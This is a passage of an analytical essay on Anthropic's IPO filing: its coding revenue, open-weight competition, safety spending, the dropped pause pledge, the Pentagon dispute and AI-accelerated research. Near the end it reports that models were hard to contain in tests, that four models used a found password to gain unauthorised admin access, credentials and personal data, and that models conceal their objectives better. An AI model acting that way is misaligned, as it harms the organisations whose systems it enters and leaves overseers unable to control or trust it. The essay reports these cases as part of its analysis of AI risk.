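Investors and analysts have mostly taken this as a warning. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, concludes that Anthropic "cannot easily slow model development", because each model generation has to bring in enough new demand to justify its high cost, and cutting research would give competitors an opening. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, describes the company as in a race against the loss of existing customers. But Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, says only that new models seem to be the key to growth.

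The figure shows that customers move to new models fast, but not that they would leave if Anthropic stopped releasing new ones. Menlo Ventures found that within a month of Claude 4's release in 2025, 45% of Anthropic's users had adopted the new Sonnet, while the share using Sonnet 3.5 had fallen from 83% to 16%. Those who upgraded were still Anthropic's customers. A company whose customers always took the latest version would earn most of its revenue from recent models whether those customers were completely loyal or about to leave.

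Telling these apart would require a period in which Anthropic released nothing while its rivals kept releasing models, and that hasn't happened. The third quarter comes closest, but Anthropic released a major model, Opus 5, on 24 July, and growth still slowed. Customers seem to want a model that compares well with the alternatives at its price. A recent release doesn't guarantee that, and neither does being the most capable. Fable 5 was Anthropic's best model on general sale in July, but most of the money went to other models.

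Coding customers probably care more than most about having the best model. Wang and colleagues found that 75% of Anthropic's customers had Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, its newest models at the time, in production. Many of OpenAI's customers were still using older models, which they had adopted early and which "work well enough". An older model can answer questions about holiday allowance, but a coding agent that fails on a hard bug wastes hours of a programmer's time. If coding customers are more demanding, Anthropic has built its business on the people who will pay most for a better model and notice soonest when Anthropic's is no longer the best. Coding revenue helps keep Anthropic at the frontier, but Anthropic would risk losing that revenue if it fell behind.

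Tunguz sees more room for models that are not the best, concluding that the market has split into segments and that some buyers are content to use old, cheap models. His evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. On OpenRouter, a year-old open-weight model from OpenAI (one that anybody can download and run) had 36% of the volume of Claude Opus 4.8, which had come out only weeks before. The gap in revenue was wider than the gap in volume, because open-weight models cost far less to use. OpenRouter also attracts startups and independent developers. Among large companies, Tully and colleagues put the open-weight share at only 11% in late 2025, down from 19% a year earlier, and the share of Chinese models at 1%.

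There were already exceptions. Tully and colleagues report that Airbnb relied heavily on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for its user-facing AI features, and that Cursor had built its in-house model on Qwen. Cursor matters more to Anthropic because it doesn't need to pay Anthropic for work its own model handles.

Open-weight models can hurt Anthropic even if few of its customers adopt them, because "they don't need to win market share to set the price" (Patience, 2026, *Edition 15*). A customer who could do routine coding on a free model has a strong argument for a discount on Claude, and price changes directly affect usage-based customers, who provide most of Anthropic's revenue. The companies giving these models away can also afford to keep doing so. Meta released an 816-billion-parameter open model in October 2026 and makes no money from it directly. Harrison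 Rolfes of PitchBook says in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* that Nvidia can offer powerful open models at low cost because its main aim is to sell more chips.

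## Whether the money and the position serve safety

Coding revenue helps safety only if Anthropic spends some of it on safety work, or uses its standing to do things that a less successful company could not. Anthropic does not seem to publish figures for its safety spending, its safety staff or the compute they use. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reports that the company was spending almost all of its revenue on research and development, and that its leaders expected the share to fall to 65%. But research and development includes training the next model, so these figures don't show how much goes to safety.

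The missing figure does most damage to the strong version of the argument, which depends on *s*, the share of each extra dollar that goes to safety work. Leaving aside any influence over rivals and governments, the dollar lowers risk overall only if safety spending does more good, dollar for dollar, than the rest of the spending does harm, by a factor of more than

(1 − *s*) / *s*

The factor is 4 if the share is 20%, and 19 if it is 5%. Amodei's phrase "a substantial fraction" is too vague to show which is closer, and he was describing the company's efforts rather than its spending. Even a published budget would show only the average share, and Anthropic might split the next dollar differently.

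The sum could still be large. At the third-quarter rate, 65% of revenue would be about $44 billion a year, and 1% of that would be $440 million. Someone who only wants safety researchers to have enough money might be content with 1%, but under the formula above, safety spending would then have to be about a hundred times as powerful as the rest.

Anthropic can point to results. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei links to a study of reward-seeking models, to the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave, and to a redacted report on the risks of the company's models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) checks part of the internal version of that report for METR, a group that evaluates frontier models. The reviewers worked from the report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut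 parts of it, though it cut nothing. The company has since begun working with outside evaluators who get access much like an employee's.

None of this shows how much Anthropic spends on safety, because a small team with good access to models can publish a lot, and filters that check every customer's request may be expensive without producing any papers. Decisions that cost Anthropic money are better evidence of its priorities.

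### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. It said the model was far better at hacking than its predecessors. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that it was unclear how much better it was in practice at finding them. On 9 June, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

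The restriction cost Anthropic about two months of general sales of its best model. It is unclear how much revenue the company lost, but its total revenue grew by 144% in the same quarter, so the loss was bearable.

A cynic could say that withholding a model as too dangerous to sell is effective advertising. A shortage of chips is a more mundane explanation. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the company admitted underestimating how much compute it would need. A company short of chips loses less by withholding an expensive model, because it can use the same chips to serve other models to its customers. Epoch's findings make Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the model credible, but a two-month wait during very fast growth is only a mild test of how much revenue the company would give up for safety.

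### Refusing the Pentagon

The dispute with the Pentagon tested the company harder. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump announced a federal government-wide ban on Claude, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company. A divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

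Anthropic lost federal business and risked losing more. It warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Revenue still grew very fast that spring, though nobody knows what it would have been without the dispute.

The refusal may have helped Anthropic's brand, especially with recruits. But Anthropic held its position after the government imposed the penalty, when a company acting for publicity would have had good reason to reconsider. This is the clearest case of Anthropic accepting a penalty to keep a principle. However, the principle concerns how customers use the models, and keeping it does not require Anthropic to develop them more slowly.

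### Commercial pressure and the pledge to pause

That same month, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, "We're under an incredible amount of commercial pressure," and added that Anthropic made things harder for itself by doing more safety work than other companies. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes him on how hard it is to survive economically while keeping the company's values and trying to keep revenue growing tenfold a year.

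In the same interview, Amodei explained how a wrong forecast could ruin the company (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). Building and reserving a data centre takes one to two years, so Anthropic has to order compute to match revenue it doesn't yet have. If it bought $1 trillion of compute a year because it expected tenfold growth to continue, and revenue came in at $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. So Amodei orders less than the most optimistic forecast would justify, and accepts that Anthropic may not be able to meet all the demand.

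Ordering less compute than its expected revenue could pay for leaves Anthropic some room to delay a model out of caution. If it had ordered enough to match all of that revenue, it could not afford to lose a fifth of it, whether because fewer customers came than expected or because it held back a model.

Eleven days after the interview, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its promise to pause. The first version, published in September 2023, had committed Anthropic to stop development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* lists the replacements: a roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but nonbinding, regular risk reports, and outside expert review in certain cases. Anthropic also turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, saying that they would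 keep risk low if every developer adopted them.

This rests on the view that one company can do little alone. In a later report, which Fudan University summarises, Anthropic argued that pausing while competitors advanced would set a lab back technically and commercially without achieving its broader safety aims.

Critics think Anthropic dropped the pledge because keeping it had become too expensive. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the company was worth around $4 billion when it made the pledge. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in the month it dropped the pledge.

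The Pentagon dispute helps in judging between these explanations, because Anthropic made both decisions at about the same time. If acting alone achieves little, then refusing the Pentagon also achieved little, since the Pentagon could turn to another developer, yet Anthropic still refused. The most obvious difference between the two cases is the amount of revenue at risk. Anthropic lost some customers by refusing the Pentagon, while a long pause would threaten most of its income, since more than 80% of that income comes from models under six months old. Anthropic could reply that a pause would also reduce its influence over how others build AI, which is a safety reason as well as a commercial one. That reply is reasonable, but it would justify dropping any promise that threatened the company's position, so outsiders should not expect Anthropic to keep such promises.

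### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

The first claim is partly right. According to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, so Anthropic hardly seems to be playing down the danger. But the wording is milder than what the company's leaders say elsewhere. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" about catastrophic or existential risk, while Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

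*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes passages in which Anthropic admits that the regulation it campaigns for could limit its products and slow its growth. In one of them, Anthropic concedes that this could happen "relative to competitors". But a law would impose these costs, so admitting them is different from promising to accept losses voluntarily.

When Mowshowitz reached the second conclusion in October, it matched everything Anthropic had said up to then. In his September plan, Amodei committed the company to outside evaluators immediately but left limits on the pace of progress to coordination between companies. In the passages Lansing quotes, Anthropic likewise asks for "industry-wide standards" on using AI to speed up AI development.

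A month later, Anthropic did slow down a little on its own. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, until at least January. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the run was due to start in November, that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if its safety and security work isn't far enough along. The company also promised not to use a new frontier model for research into more capable successors for 14 days after training it. Amodei said this wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

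Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. If six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI, as Häggström supposes, the waits would add up to 84 days. Even that overstates the delay, because Anthropic can keep using its previous model for the same research during each wait.

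The six-week delay is the more substantial concession, but its cost is also uncertain. Chips not training a model can serve customers, and Anthropic has been renting extra compute at high prices. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading proves little, but it doesn't support the fear that investors would punish any delay.

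Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, suspects that slowing the frontier protects the companies already there. That could be true of a law that is hard for newcomers to comply with, but it does not explain a delay that binds only Anthropic and gives its rivals six weeks to catch up. Mowshowitz's October conclusion needs a small correction, because Anthropic will slow down alone by a few weeks, though it has offered nothing longer unless the others slow down too.

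Anthropic's lobbying is harder to judge. Lansing, citing Politico, says the company quietly promoted a bill that would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the leaked draft would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. Amodei wrote in November that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. If Anthropic's standing gets a law like that passed, it will have served safety in a way that research funding could not.

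### Doubts among the staff

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation, resigned in September. The State of AI reports his view that the safety work there is sincere but hard to protect while competitors keep advancing. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance of that happening within ten years above 10%.

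In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and have found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

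Anthropic had already disclosed similar incidents. Mills reports that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

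If Anthropic keeps its strongest models to itself, its coding customers will be funding models they can't use. The company could still use those models for research, including on their successors.

### Coding agents and the speed of AI research

The most serious objection to the strong version is that the product that earns the money also speeds up AI research. Anthropic's figures support this objection. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes the figure in its title from an October securities filing. Anthropic also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation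 of AI. Anthropic warns in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that automated research could amplify the other dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go roughly 1.35 times as fast (1 / (1 − 0.26)). If Claude's share were 75%, research would go about four times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because many experiments have to wait for chips. The 90% figure is a poor guide to speed, since writing code is only one part of research.

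Google DeepMind's evidence against the objection has weakened. In October 2026 the lab reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The October report is still a good reason not to treat lines of code as progress, but there is now not much reason to conclude from it that coding agents leave the pace of research unchanged.

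Anthropic could use Claude for its own research without selling it, so the objection also needs a link between sales and research. There are at least two such links: customers' money helps pay for the next model, and competing for programmers as customers pushes Anthropic to improve the skills that AI research uses. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic claims in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it does not get AI to improve AI.

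One reply is that rivals would build coding agents anyway. They plainly would, since OpenAI sells Codex and Google's models already write most of DeepMind's code. But the reply works only if they would have built equally good ones equally soon, and Amodei accepts that a leading company accelerates the field. The reply also depends on the rivals being less careful. A commenter on a forum post about the Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself* asks which less cautious developers the company has in mind. Trent notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace within hours. Endorsing an essay doesn't commit anyone to anything, so this doesn't prove they would slow down. But the endorsements make it harder for Anthropic to take their recklessness as given when it could propose terms and see who accepts.

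The same tools also speed up safety research, and Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly perform that research. But the tools help only if they speed up safety research more than capabilities research. If they make both *k* times as fast, then by the time AI reaches a dangerous level, researchers will have done the same amount of safety work as they would have done without the tools. Legislators and outside evaluators, whom Claude speeds up much less, will have had less time to act. The 14-day wait favors safety research, because it keeps new models off capabilities research while leaving Anthropic free to use them for safety.

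It is also unclear whether people can trust safety research done by the models they are trying to make safe. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that misaligned behaviour inside the company "could undermine that work" or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. Nolan reports that Anthropic also admits models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may make it harder for the company to measure how well aligned they are. Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic does not say how likely this one is. But if it happened, Anthropic's safety research could speed up while producing wrong results that the company could not easily detect.
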